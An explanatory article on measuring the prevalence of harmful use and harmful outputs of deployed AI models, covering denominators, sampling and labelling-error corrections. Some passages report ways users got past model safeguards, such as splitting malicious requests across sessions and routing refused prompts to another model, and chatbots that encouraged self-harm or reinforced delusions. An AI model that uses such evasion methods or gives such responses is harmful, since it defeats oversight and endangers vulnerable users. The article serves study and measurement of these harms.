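# How often deployed AI models are misused or produce harmful outputs, and how the rates are estimated

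## What does a rate of harmful use or harmful output measure?

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer requests from a great many people and from other programs. The requests and the model's responses are the model's traffic. Most of it is homework, office work, code and conversation. A small part consists of requests for help with a fraud, a cyberattack or a weapon, or responses that could injure the person reading them. Developers want to know how small that part is so they can decide where to put safeguards and whether a new model behaves better than the old one. They may also need the figure for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

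A rate of harmful use or harmful output is usually called prevalence, meaning the share of messages, conversations or users that has some stated property. Interpreting it requires knowing what was counted in the numerator and in the denominator. Published figures on AI misuse are often unclear about one or the other, and many are counts with no denominator.

### Requests, responses, consequences and bans

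Harmful use is a user's attempt to get help with something harmful or forbidden, whether or not the model helps. Harmful output is a response that is itself harmful or breaks the developer's rules, whatever the user intended. One often occurs without the other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the case of an Iranian operator who wanted phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine in ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, so every ten of them would add ten to a count of harmful use but at most one to a count of harmful output. A person who writes to a chatbot during a psychotic episode, on the other hand, is not misusing it, but a reply that reinforces the person's delusion is a harmful output. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is mainly about responses of this kind.

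Harm in the world is separate from both harmful use and harmful output. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed. Developers cannot count on learning the outcome this way, and knowing it may not help them stop the harm. When Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, the platform kept running on the customer's own machines.

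Bad responses can far outnumber recorded injuries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimate that in about 4 million conversations in 2025, people in the United States sought support over suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. In a database of AI incidents that the OECD compiles from news reports, they found three individual cases for the same year, after removing duplicates and general stories about the problem. The two numbers differ partly because the first counts responses and the second counts tragedies that reached the press. The 4 million is also a rough estimate, made by extending figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot.

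Banned accounts are the easiest thing to count but probably the hardest to interpret. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 690,000 in the same months of 2025. This does not establish that misuse of Claude grew sixteenfold, because the 2026 page lists breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries among the grounds for a ban, while the 2025 page mentioned only the Usage Policy. One person or company can also hold many accounts. In its September report, Anthropic attributes 5,380 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which was relaying its own customers' requests to Claude and saving the answers for training. Some bans are also mistakes. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and won 42,000, about 11%, but appeals amounted to only 3.5% of the bans, so the error rate among bans that were not appealed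 is unknown.

### Cases and reports without a denominator

The September report shows in detail how certain kinds of misuse happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they do. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyberattacks to biological research. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". According to its *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators get their leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. The report leaves out any operation that triggered none of these, and readers can't tell from it how many there were. Dividing the number of cases by the number of Claude conversations would therefore not give a meaningful rate.

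One passage comes closer to a measurement because it defines the period and the population. Anthropic examined one month's use of Claude that it had linked to institutions of hostile states, and counted about 35 separate research projects, most of them ordinary civilian work. But a rate can't be calculated from this count without the number of accounts or conversations examined.

Percentages can have the same weakness. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The share they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The denominator includes only these accounts, which they selected because the records were detailed enough to analyse, so the rise may or may not hold for attackers in general. They acknowledge that better detection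 may have contributed to it. The evidence on cyberattacks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is similarly ambiguous, because more recorded attacks could mean that AI is helping attackers or that defenders have become better at noticing them.

Reports from users and journalists are also hard to convert into a rate, a problem drug regulators have long known about. The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, but its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* states that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events". Many people never report side effects, and the number who do depends partly on publicity and how long the drug has been on sale. A popular drug also gets more reports simply because more people take it.

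Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together people's readiness to report, the amount of use, and the frequency of harm per use. For self-harm, they estimate that the number of bad responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number of conversations in which people sought support related to self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate of bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about a third, even as their number grew. For cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not find a usable denominator and declined to name a trend, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and nobody reports the ones that fail.

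### Messages, conversations and users

The rate also depends on whether the denominator counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in a week, who hold 5,000 conversations containing 50,000 messages. Sixty of the messages are harmful. The table gives the rates for two ways those sixty messages might be spread across users and conversations.

| Unit | Total in the week | Ten users, each with two harmful conversations of three harmful messages | One user, with all sixty in a single conversation |
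|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50,000 | 60 (0.12%) | 60 (0.12%) |
| Conversations | 5,000 | 20 (0.4%) | 1 (0.02%) |
| Users | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

In the first case, a journalist could write that 1% of users misuse the service, the company could reply that 99.88% of messages are harmless, and both would be correct. The rate per conversation is usually higher than the rate per message, because one harmful message is enough to make a conversation count. The last column shows an exception, in which a single long conversation contains all the harmful messages.

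When the unit is a user, the rate also depends on the length of the period. If the same 1,000 people use a service every week and ten of them misuse it each week, the monthly rate is 1% when it is always the same ten and 4% when it is ten new people each week.

Published rates also depend on whether they count users, conversations or messages. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference between two measures of the same conduct. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023 for hostile, coercive and toxic messages from users. At least one of their two automated detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations.

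The best unit depends on the question. The message is the natural unit for judging a filter that runs on every message. Estimating how many people are at risk requires counting users over a specified period.

### Classifiers and the running example

The calculations that follow use one invented service. It handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful (0.01%, or one in 10,000). A conversation counts as harmful if a careful reviewer, applying the developer's written rules to the whole conversation, would label it harmful. The arithmetic is the same whether the rules concern the user's request or the model's response.

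No team can read 10 million conversations a day, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain only one harmful conversation on average. Developers therefore rely on classifiers, which are automated systems that label or score a message or conversation as harmful or not. A classifier can be as simple as a list of word patterns. A grader is a language model that developers prompt to do the same job by applying written criteria.

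Three numbers describe how well a classifier works:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly harmful items that it flags. With a sensitivity of 90%, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations.
- Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves alone. A specificity of 99.9% sounds excellent, but the service has 9,999,000 harmless conversations a day, and the classifier would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.
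- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. In this case it is 900 out of roughly 10,900, or about 8%.

OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Estimates also come with a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in sampling. A 95% interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value 95 times in 100. The interval doesn't allow for a different choice of definition, so even a narrow one can be far from the estimate that another definition would give. Zeng and colleagues give their 4.96% an interval of 4.92% to 4.99%. They then narrowed the definition to mistreatment aimed at the assistant itself and had a grader check samples of the flags against a fixed rubric. The word patterns for attempts to override the model's rules were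 right 82% of the time, and those for identity-based hate 1.3% of the time. After allowing for false flags, the estimate was 0.90%, with an interval of 0.82% to 0.99%. Zeng and colleagues add that neither figure is a rate for deployed models in general, since the conversations come from public sites where people go to test and compare models.

### One dataset, several rates

Schools provide a clearer example of how a rate depends on the definition used. Securly sells internet filtering and safety monitoring to American school districts. Its *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,196,304 conversations that 116,950 students held with ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots on school devices between December 2025 and February 2026. Klein (2026) reported in the Education Week article *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* that about one in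 five of these interactions was problematic, and gave cheating, self-harm and bullying as examples.

The one in five consists of 241,519 conversations in which the software "deflected" at least one prompt, meaning it blocked or redirected a request that broke the district's rules. Of these, 94.6% were attempts to get schoolwork done. Securly's example is a multiple-choice question about Puritanism. Without the schoolwork, about 13,000 conversations remain, or 1.1% of the total. Leaving out games as well brings the figure to roughly 0.65%, and hate alone accounts for about 0.08%. A writer could defend any of these as the rate of problematic use, though the largest, one in five, is about 250 times the smallest. Each district also writes its own rules, so the question about Puritanism can be a violation in one district but not in another.

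The more worrying number in the study comes from a different tool, which scans for signs of self-harm, violence and bullying. It flagged 24,174 prompts, and both Securly and Education Week put potentially unsafe use at about 2%. Securly describes this as 2% of prompts, but 24,174 is 2% of the number of conversations. Because a conversation can contain many prompts, the share of prompts is probably lower. Dividing a count of separate events by a count of conversations can even give a rate above 100%. Securly's update, *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), reports 2,784,132 separate deflections in 486,744 conversations, and dividing those deflections by all 2.25 million conversations would give 124%. Another error, of unknown size, lowers the 2% figure, because the flags come only from schools that use the scanning tool, while the total appears to include schools that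 do not.

A flag is also not a confirmed case, and Securly does not publish the precision of its tool. Klein notes that the company flagged 2% of AI interactions but only 0.4% of students' web searches. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, said it was too early to explain the difference, and noted that Securly had refined its search detection for many years while its work on AI was brand new. Some of the fivefold gap may therefore come from differences between the detectors rather than from student behavior. Securly also sells the products that do the deflecting and flagging, so it benefits when the need for them looks large. The "one in five" figure mostly measures homework use, but the data still have value because a few of the flagged students were plainly in danger and the company alerted their districts.

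### Hidden intent and divided work

Even with a good definition, a reviewer has only the transcript to judge from. A request to find the weak point in a piece of server software looks the same whether it comes from the engineer who maintains the server or from someone planning to break in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this as a basic difficulty for safeguards in cybersecurity. The September report includes a similar case from biology, a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application proposed to find the genes that shut down a host's antiviral defences and to show that deleting one weakens the virus. The same knowledge would also help someone who wanted to keep or strengthen that function. Anthropic concluded that it cannot reliably identify intent in such technical work, and even after a full investigation it does not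 assert that the scientists meant any harm. Whether to count their conversations in the numerator is a policy decision that more careful reading would not settle.

Sometimes nothing in the text of a conversation shows that it is harmful. A China-based studio used Claude to play the people on a network of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model looked like those of any roleplay app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". A reviewer who read a random sample of these conversations would have marked nearly all of them harmless. Suppose an operation of this size ran on the invented service and each of the 25,000 people had just one conversation, which makes about 1,800 conversations a day. Once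 the developer discovered the fraud, its count of harmful conversations would rise from 1,000 a day to 2,800, even though the transcripts were the same.

Dividing the work across conversations or accounts has a similar effect. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that emerge only across separate conversations, where a later request looks benign to anyone who has not seen the earlier one. Users who want to avoid detection divide their work on purpose. The Iranian operator whose direct requests Claude mostly refused had more success after breaking the project into small web-development tasks and spreading them over later sessions. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Counting by account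 would give one offender in nine, and counting by conversation could easily give none if each session dealt with a piece of code that had an innocent use.

The pieces of an operation may be in different companies' records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. In one of the biological cases, Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers. Its developer had set it up so that prompts Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model, and the developer's test counted it as a failure if such a prompt reached Claude. Such routing lowers the rate of harmful use in Anthropic's traffic while the research continues unchanged, and any harmful output is logged by another company, which has no record of the rest of the work.

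## How many conversations must be reviewed to measure a rare harm?

After defining what counts as harmful, a developer can estimate the rate by having reviewers label a sample of conversations. The rarer the harm, the larger the sample must be. The calculations below assume that every label is correct. In practice, reviewers and graders make mistakes, which can badly distort the estimated rate when the harm is rare.

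### Simple random sampling

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection. The share of harmful conversations in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of the true rate, which means that it is right on average over many repeated samples, though any one sample can be off. If the true rate is p and reviewers read n conversations, the typical size of the error is √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. To get within a fraction r of the true rate that often, set 1.96 standard errors equal to r × p and solve for n:

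n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (r² × p)

On the invented service p is 0.0001. For an estimate within 20% either way, r is 0.2, and n comes to about 960,000. The developer would have to review nearly a tenth of a day's traffic to learn that the rate is somewhere around 0.008% to 0.012%. At one minute per conversation, that is 16,000 hours of reading, or roughly eight people working for a year. (If only that one day mattered, the number would drop to about 876,000, because the sample would be a sizeable part of the whole. The figures below leave this saving out, since a sample spread over many days would not earn it.)

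The precision depends almost entirely on the number of harmful conversations in the sample, and 960,000 reviews would turn up only 96. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube measures the share of videos that break its rules. It gives the same rule of thumb, that keeping the error within 20% takes roughly 100 positive labels. A harm ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as many reviews for the same relative error, and halving the error takes four times as many.

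Language models make it practical to label samples of this size. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had graders label uniform samples of about 200,000 conversations from each of three ChatGPT deployments and 700,000 from a fourth. Even samples this large contain few cases of the rarest harms. They found unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4. At that rate, 700,000 responses would contain about 26 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 40%. They also note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

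### When the sample contains no harm

Suppose that reviewers read n conversations and find nothing. If the true rate is p, each conversation has a chance of 1 − p of being harmless, and the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is the value of p at which an empty sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

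When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use it when reading reports of operations without complications, if the sample has more than 30 patients.

By this rule, finding no harmful conversations in 30,000 reviews puts the rate below 0.01%. Finding none in 10,000 only puts it below 0.03%. On the invented service, 37% of samples of 10,000 would contain no harmful conversations, even though 1,000 take place every day. Ruling out a more common problem takes far fewer reviews. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to transcripts of AI agents taking tests, where about 60 clean transcripts can rule out a violation rate of 5%, provided the reviewers miss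 nothing.

Adding the rule's limits for several harms gives too high a limit on their combined rate. Suppose a developer checks the same 30,000 conversations for ten kinds of harm and finds none. The rule gives a limit of 0.01% for each kind, and the ten limits sum to 0.1%. But applying the rule to all ten kinds together also gives a limit of 0.01%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its limits are pessimistic and combining several compounds the pessimism.

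In other cases the rule of three is too optimistic. Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-5.4 had developed any new type of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They assumed their audit would detect a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such types. With 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was 0.00286%, or about 20 occurrences in the sample. The rule of three would have given 0.0004%.

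### Intervals for small counts

The usual textbook confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the sample. It relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the count is small. One harmful conversation in 10,000 gives an interval from −0.01% to 0.03%, even though a rate can't be negative. No harmful conversations gives an interval from zero to zero, even though a sample can't establish that the harm never happens. If a sample happens to include too few harmful conversations, the estimate is too low and the interval is too narrow.

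Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the share of these intervals that contain the true value varies erratically, and that the textbook rules for when to use them are unreliable. For small samples they recommend two alternatives, including the Wilson interval. It consists of every true rate for which the observed count would lie within 1.96 standard errors of the expected count, with the standard error calculated from that rate instead of from the sample. For one harmful conversation in 10,000, the Wilson interval runs from 0.002% to 0.057%. An exact interval, which uses the binomial probabilities directly, as the rule of three does, runs from 0.0003% to 0.056%. With 96 harmful conversations, the choice hardly matters. The normal interval covers counts from 77 to 115, and the Wilson interval covers 79 to 117.

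### Stratified sampling

Most of the 960,000 reviewed conversations would be harmless ones about things like homework and recipes. A developer with a classifier can use its reviews more efficiently through stratified sampling, which means dividing the traffic into groups by classifier score and sampling each group at its own rate. Suppose that the 1% of conversations with the highest scores on the invented service contain 90% of the harm.

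| Group | Share of traffic | Conversations a day | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 1% | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| Low-scoring | 99% | 9,900,000 | 100 | 0.001% |

Reviewers label a random sample from each group, and the developer multiplies each group's harm rate by its share of traffic and adds the results. The classifier affects only a conversation's chance of being sampled. Reviewers still decide whether the conversation is harmful, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

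The remaining choice is how to divide the reviews. Let W be a group's share of traffic, n the number of reviews it gets, and S the spread of the labels within it, √(p(1 − p)). The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂

One more review in a group lowers that group's term by W²S²/(n(n + 1)), or roughly (WS/n)². If an extra review would help more in one group than in the other, the developer can improve the estimate without adding reviews by moving one there. At the best split, no such move would help, so WS/n must be the same in both groups, which means each group should get reviews in proportion to W × S. This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the full derivation.

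For the high-scoring group, W × S is 0.01 × √(0.009 × 0.991), or about 0.00094. For the low-scoring group it is 0.99 × √0.0000101, or about 0.00315. The low-scoring group should therefore get 77% of the reviews. With this split the variance simplifies to (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂)²/n, and an error of 20% of the true rate, or 0.00002, requires

n = 1.96² × (0.00094 + 0.00315)² / 0.00002² ≈ 161,000

About 37,000 reviews go to the high-scoring group and 124,000 to the low-scoring group. The total, about 161,000, is roughly a sixth of what simple random sampling needs.

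About three-quarters of the reviews go to the low-scoring group, where harm is rare, because each harmful conversation found there has a large effect on the estimate. On average, the 124,000 low-scoring reviews turn up just over one harmful conversation, while the 37,000 high-scoring reviews turn up about 334. Each one found in the low-scoring group represents about 80 in the traffic, compared with 2.7 for each one found in the high-scoring group. Finding one more or one fewer among the low scores therefore changes the estimate as much as a difference of 30 among the high scores. Other ways of dividing the work require more reviews to reach the same 20% error, as the table shows.

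| Share of reviews given to the high-scoring group | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1%, in proportion to traffic | 953,000 |
| 23%, the optimal split | 161,000 |
| 50% | 207,000 |
| 90%, in proportion to harm | 960,000 |

A team that assigned 90% of its reviews to the group with 90% of the harm would lose the entire benefit of the classifier. Splitting reviews evenly between the groups is reasonable when the rates are uncertain.

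If some groups take longer to review than others, each group's share should also be divided by the square root of its time per review, and the shares rescaled to total 100%. If high-scoring conversations take four times as long to read because they are long or ambiguous, the best share for that group falls from 23% to 13%.

The saving depends heavily on the classifier. If the top 1% of scores held only half of the harm, the developer would need about 575,000 reviews. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports much smaller gains from using automatic scores to decide which AI responses people should rate. On one dataset of preferences between responses, scores from a Mistral model reduced the squared error by 3% and scores from a Qwen model reduced it by 7%. In some other settings, the same principle made results worse. A good score can help far more when the events are rare, which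 they weren't in those datasets, but a developer still shouldn't assume a sixfold saving before testing its own classifier.

### Two problems with the optimal split

The figure of 161,000 is correct for the average size of the error, but the sample from the low-scoring group would be expected to contain just over one harmful conversation, and about 29% of such samples would contain none. The developer would then estimate about 900 harmful conversations a day, all from the high-scoring group, with a textbook interval of roughly 804 to 996, which excludes the true number of 1,000. Applying the rule of three to the low-scoring group would better reflect the uncertainty. After 124,000 reviews that found no harmful conversations, the group could still contain up to 240 a day.

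Liu encountered this problem at YouTube and notes that sampling by score makes it worse, because it assigns fewer reviews to the groups where positives are already scarce. In a simulation of a similar design, the samples with no positives in the low-risk group had standard errors about 40% too small on average. In another simulation, built to resemble YouTube's data, confidence intervals based on the normal approximation performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. YouTube uses a version of the Wilson interval adapted to stratified samples.

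The other difficulty is that the optimal split depends on the rate in each group, which the developer doesn't yet know. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the remaining reviews can fail when harm is rare. On the invented service, a pilot of 10,000 low-scoring conversations would contain no harm 90% of the time. The estimated spread would then be zero, and the formula would assign the group no further reviews.

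Morikawa and colleagues tested this in simulations with five groups whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Relying on a small pilot gave a squared error up to 38 times that of the optimal split. Updating the estimates after every review but ignoring their uncertainty was even worse, at up to 79 times. Dividing the reviews equally was never more than 1.5 times worse than the optimum. To account for uncertainty, their own method randomly draws a plausible spread for each group before each review, then chooses the group where the review would help most if those draws were correct. It stayed within about 15% of the optimum. There is no reason to expect the same performance at a rate of 0.001%, far below any they tested, but their advice to set a minimum number of reviews for every group is even more important there.

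### Leaving out the low-scoring group

Many moderation teams review only the conversations their classifier ranks highest. This makes sense for removing harmful material but not for measuring how common it is. On the invented service, a team that read all 100,000 high-scoring conversations would find 900 harmful ones. That count would have no sampling error, but it would be 10% too low because it would leave out the harmful conversations with low scores.

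The team could not correct for this because it could not know that the missing share is 10%. Suppose users discover a phrasing that the classifier scores as harmless, and harmful conversations in the low-scoring group rise from 100 to 1,000 a day. The true total nearly doubles to 1,900, but the team still reports 900. If existing users switch to the new phrasing instead, the reported rate falls while the harm stays the same. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, explains that weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection only if the team knows those chances and none is zero.

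The remedy is to randomly sample the conversations that the classifier would exclude. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives what such an audit can guarantee and shows that the guarantee fails if the team adjusts its filter after seeing the audit's labels. The audits also require large samples. If reviewers checked about 30,000 conversations from the low-scoring group and found no harm, that would show only that the group contains fewer than about 1,000 harmful conversations a day. Lowering that limit to 100 would take about 300,000 reviews with no harm found, nearly twice the size of the whole stratified sample.

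### Sampling in proportion to a score

Dividing conversations into two groups discards information from a score that can take any value between 0 and 1. A developer can instead give each conversation its own chance of selection, which rises with its score. Liu shows that the best chance is proportional to the square root of the harm rate at that score. On the invented service, a high-scoring conversation is about 890 times as likely to be harmful as a low-scoring one, so it should be about 30 times as likely to be selected.

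To undo the unequal chances, the developer weights each harmful conversation by the inverse of its chance. A conversation with a one in 80 chance of selection counts as 80 when it is selected and as nothing when it isn't, so on average it counts as one. There are two standard forms of this weight:

- The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator is for sampling with replacement, where the same conversation can come up more than once. If a conversation has probability q on each of n draws, it adds 1/(nq) to the estimated total each time it comes up.
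- The Horvitz-Thompson estimator uses the probability π that the conversation enters the sample at all. Each sampled conversation counts once, with a weight of 1/π. It also works for sampling without replacement.

The Hansen-Hurwitz and Horvitz-Thompson weights are nearly the same when each conversation has a small chance of being drawn. If a conversation's chance on each draw, q, is one in 2 million and there are 100,000 draws, its Hansen-Hurwitz weight is 20. Its chance of being drawn at least once is 4.88%, which gives a Horvitz-Thompson weight of 20.5. The weights diverge for items that the sample is almost certain to include, such as a video with a large share of all views.

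Very small chances of selection are risky because they produce very large weights. Liu recommends choosing 10% to 50% of the sample by simple random sampling, so that conversations with low scores always have some chance of selection. With 10%, no conversation can count for more than ten times what it would in a simple random sample. The weights are also valid only if reviewers finish the whole sample. If harmful conversations take longer to verify, an estimate based on the reviews completed so far will be too low.

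For YouTube, sampling by score more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and made the intervals over 30% narrower. Doubling the size of a random sample would also narrow the intervals by about 30%, so precision improved less than the increase in violating videos suggests.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

The most complete published account of such a system comes from Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Pinterest has run the system daily for over a year.

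Each image or video gets a sampling weight equal to its views that day multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps the weight above zero, and content that has no score yet typically receives the day's median. To draw the sample in one pass through the logs, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −ln(U) divided by the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. The estimate then divides each sampled item's views by its weight, so the views cancel and the item counts in inverse proportion to its score. A violating image with a score of 0.1 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

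A language model labels the sample, using a prompt that policy experts have reviewed. Before a new measurement goes live, Pinterest tests the model on content labelled by those experts and compares its estimates with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample. The model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy. It labels content about 15 times faster than human review alone and at less than a tenth of the cost, so Pinterest can publish an estimate with a 95% interval every day. For three policies described as typical, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day and can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

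Sampling by both the score and the views found 6 to 11 times as many violating items as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps its actual rates secret, so outsiders can't tell how much narrower its intervals became. The intervals narrowed by 46% in a simulation with invented data, which Dobi and colleagues describe in enough detail for others to repeat.

In the same simulation, favouring high scores too strongly made the estimate less precise. With the score raised to the fourth power, 20% of the sample was violating content, compared with 1.9% under the normal settings, but the interval was 2.9 times wider because a few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated the result. Pinterest checks for this with the Kish effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Ten items with equal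 weights have an effective size of ten. If one of them has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective size is about 1.2. In the fourth-power simulation, the effective size fell to about 1% of the actual sample.

The Kish effective size accounts for the precision lost to uneven weights but not for the precision gained from the extra harmful items. The optimal stratified sample on the invented service has a Kish effective size of 126,000, although it is as precise as a random sample of 960,000. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a classifier that had become much less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased and the interval widened by 63%, but the effective size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also tracks the number of violating items.

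Chat services could use most of this design. A conversation usually has one reader, so the weight would depend only on the score, not on views. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly, but they suggest stratified sampling as a way for future work to find rarer failures.

Pinterest also reuses its labels. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) divide the scores into ranges, estimate the rate in each range from the daily sample, and apply those rates to any other set of views that has scores. On the invented service, if the high-scoring group grew from 100,000 to 120,000 conversations, this method would raise the estimate from 1,000 to about 1,180 without any new reviews. The method assumes that the rate in each range is the same in every set of views, which can fail when a change acts on the scores themselves. In one experiment, Pinterest filtered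 out items with high scores in a category. The method estimated that the category's share of views had fallen by 27%, but direct labelling put the fall at 19%.

### Repeated users and changing weeks

The formulas so far apply only when the conversations are independent. They are not independent if a developer samples users and reviews everything they wrote, because a person who asks for help with one fraud will probably ask again. Suppose the developer reviews ten conversations from each of 96,000 users, 960,000 in total. If the harmful users are harmful in all ten, the sample contains about 96 harmful conversations as before, but they come from only about ten people. The error grows from 20% to about 63%, and the estimate is no more precise than one from 96,000 independent conversations.

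A user's conversations usually resemble each other less than this. If each user contributes m conversations, and the labels of any two from the same user have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the actual size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, which leaves an effective sample of about 260,000. Sampling conversations directly avoids this loss when estimating the rate for a particular day, but not when the developer wants to apply the result to next month, because a few heavy users, or a large operation such as the dating-app network, may be gone by then.

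Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks, so they can't attribute the variation to users alone. Whatever the cause, a large sample from one day may estimate the month's rate poorly, even if it measures that day's rate precisely.

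Suppose the invented service's daily rate varies around 0.01% with a standard deviation of 30%. If the developer does all 960,000 reviews on conversations from one day, its estimate of the long-run rate can be off by about 62%, mostly because that day may be unusual. If it reviews 34,000 conversations a day for four weeks, about the same total, the error falls to about 23%. This calculation optimistically assumes that the days are unrelated. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, a week of measurements gives only as much information as about three independent days. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat their formula for detectable weekly changes as a best case and check it against past data. They have also found that, for many policies, sampling error accounts for less of the daily movement than shifts in topic and inconsistent labelling, which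 a larger sample does not fix.

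## How do labelling errors distort a rate, and how are they corrected?

Classifiers, graders and human reviewers all make mistakes, which the sample size calculations above don't account for. When harm is rare, wrongly flagging harmless conversations distorts the rate much more than missing harmful ones, because there are many more harmless conversations.

### The apparent rate

The apparent rate is the share of conversations that a classifier flags, before any correction for its errors. The flags include the harmful conversations it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

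apparent rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

On the invented service, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% gives

0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00109

or 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate. That is 10,899 flags a day, of which, as before, only about 8% are correct. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, the number of flags would rise by just 8%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

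Missed harm lowers the measured rate, and false flags raise it. For this classifier, the two errors would cancel at a true rate of about 1%, and the further the true rate falls below that, the more the measured rate overstates it. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest therefore tune their labelling prompts mainly to avoid false flags, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. When a measured rate jumps, they relabel the same sample and send the items that most affect the estimate to policy experts before accepting the rise as real.

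### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A developer that knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the prevalence. Write p for the prevalence, a for the apparent rate, and Se and Sp for the sensitivity and specificity. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

a = p × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

and rearranging gives

p = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the invented service, it gives (0.0010899 − 0.001) / 0.899 = 0.0001, the true rate of 0.01%.

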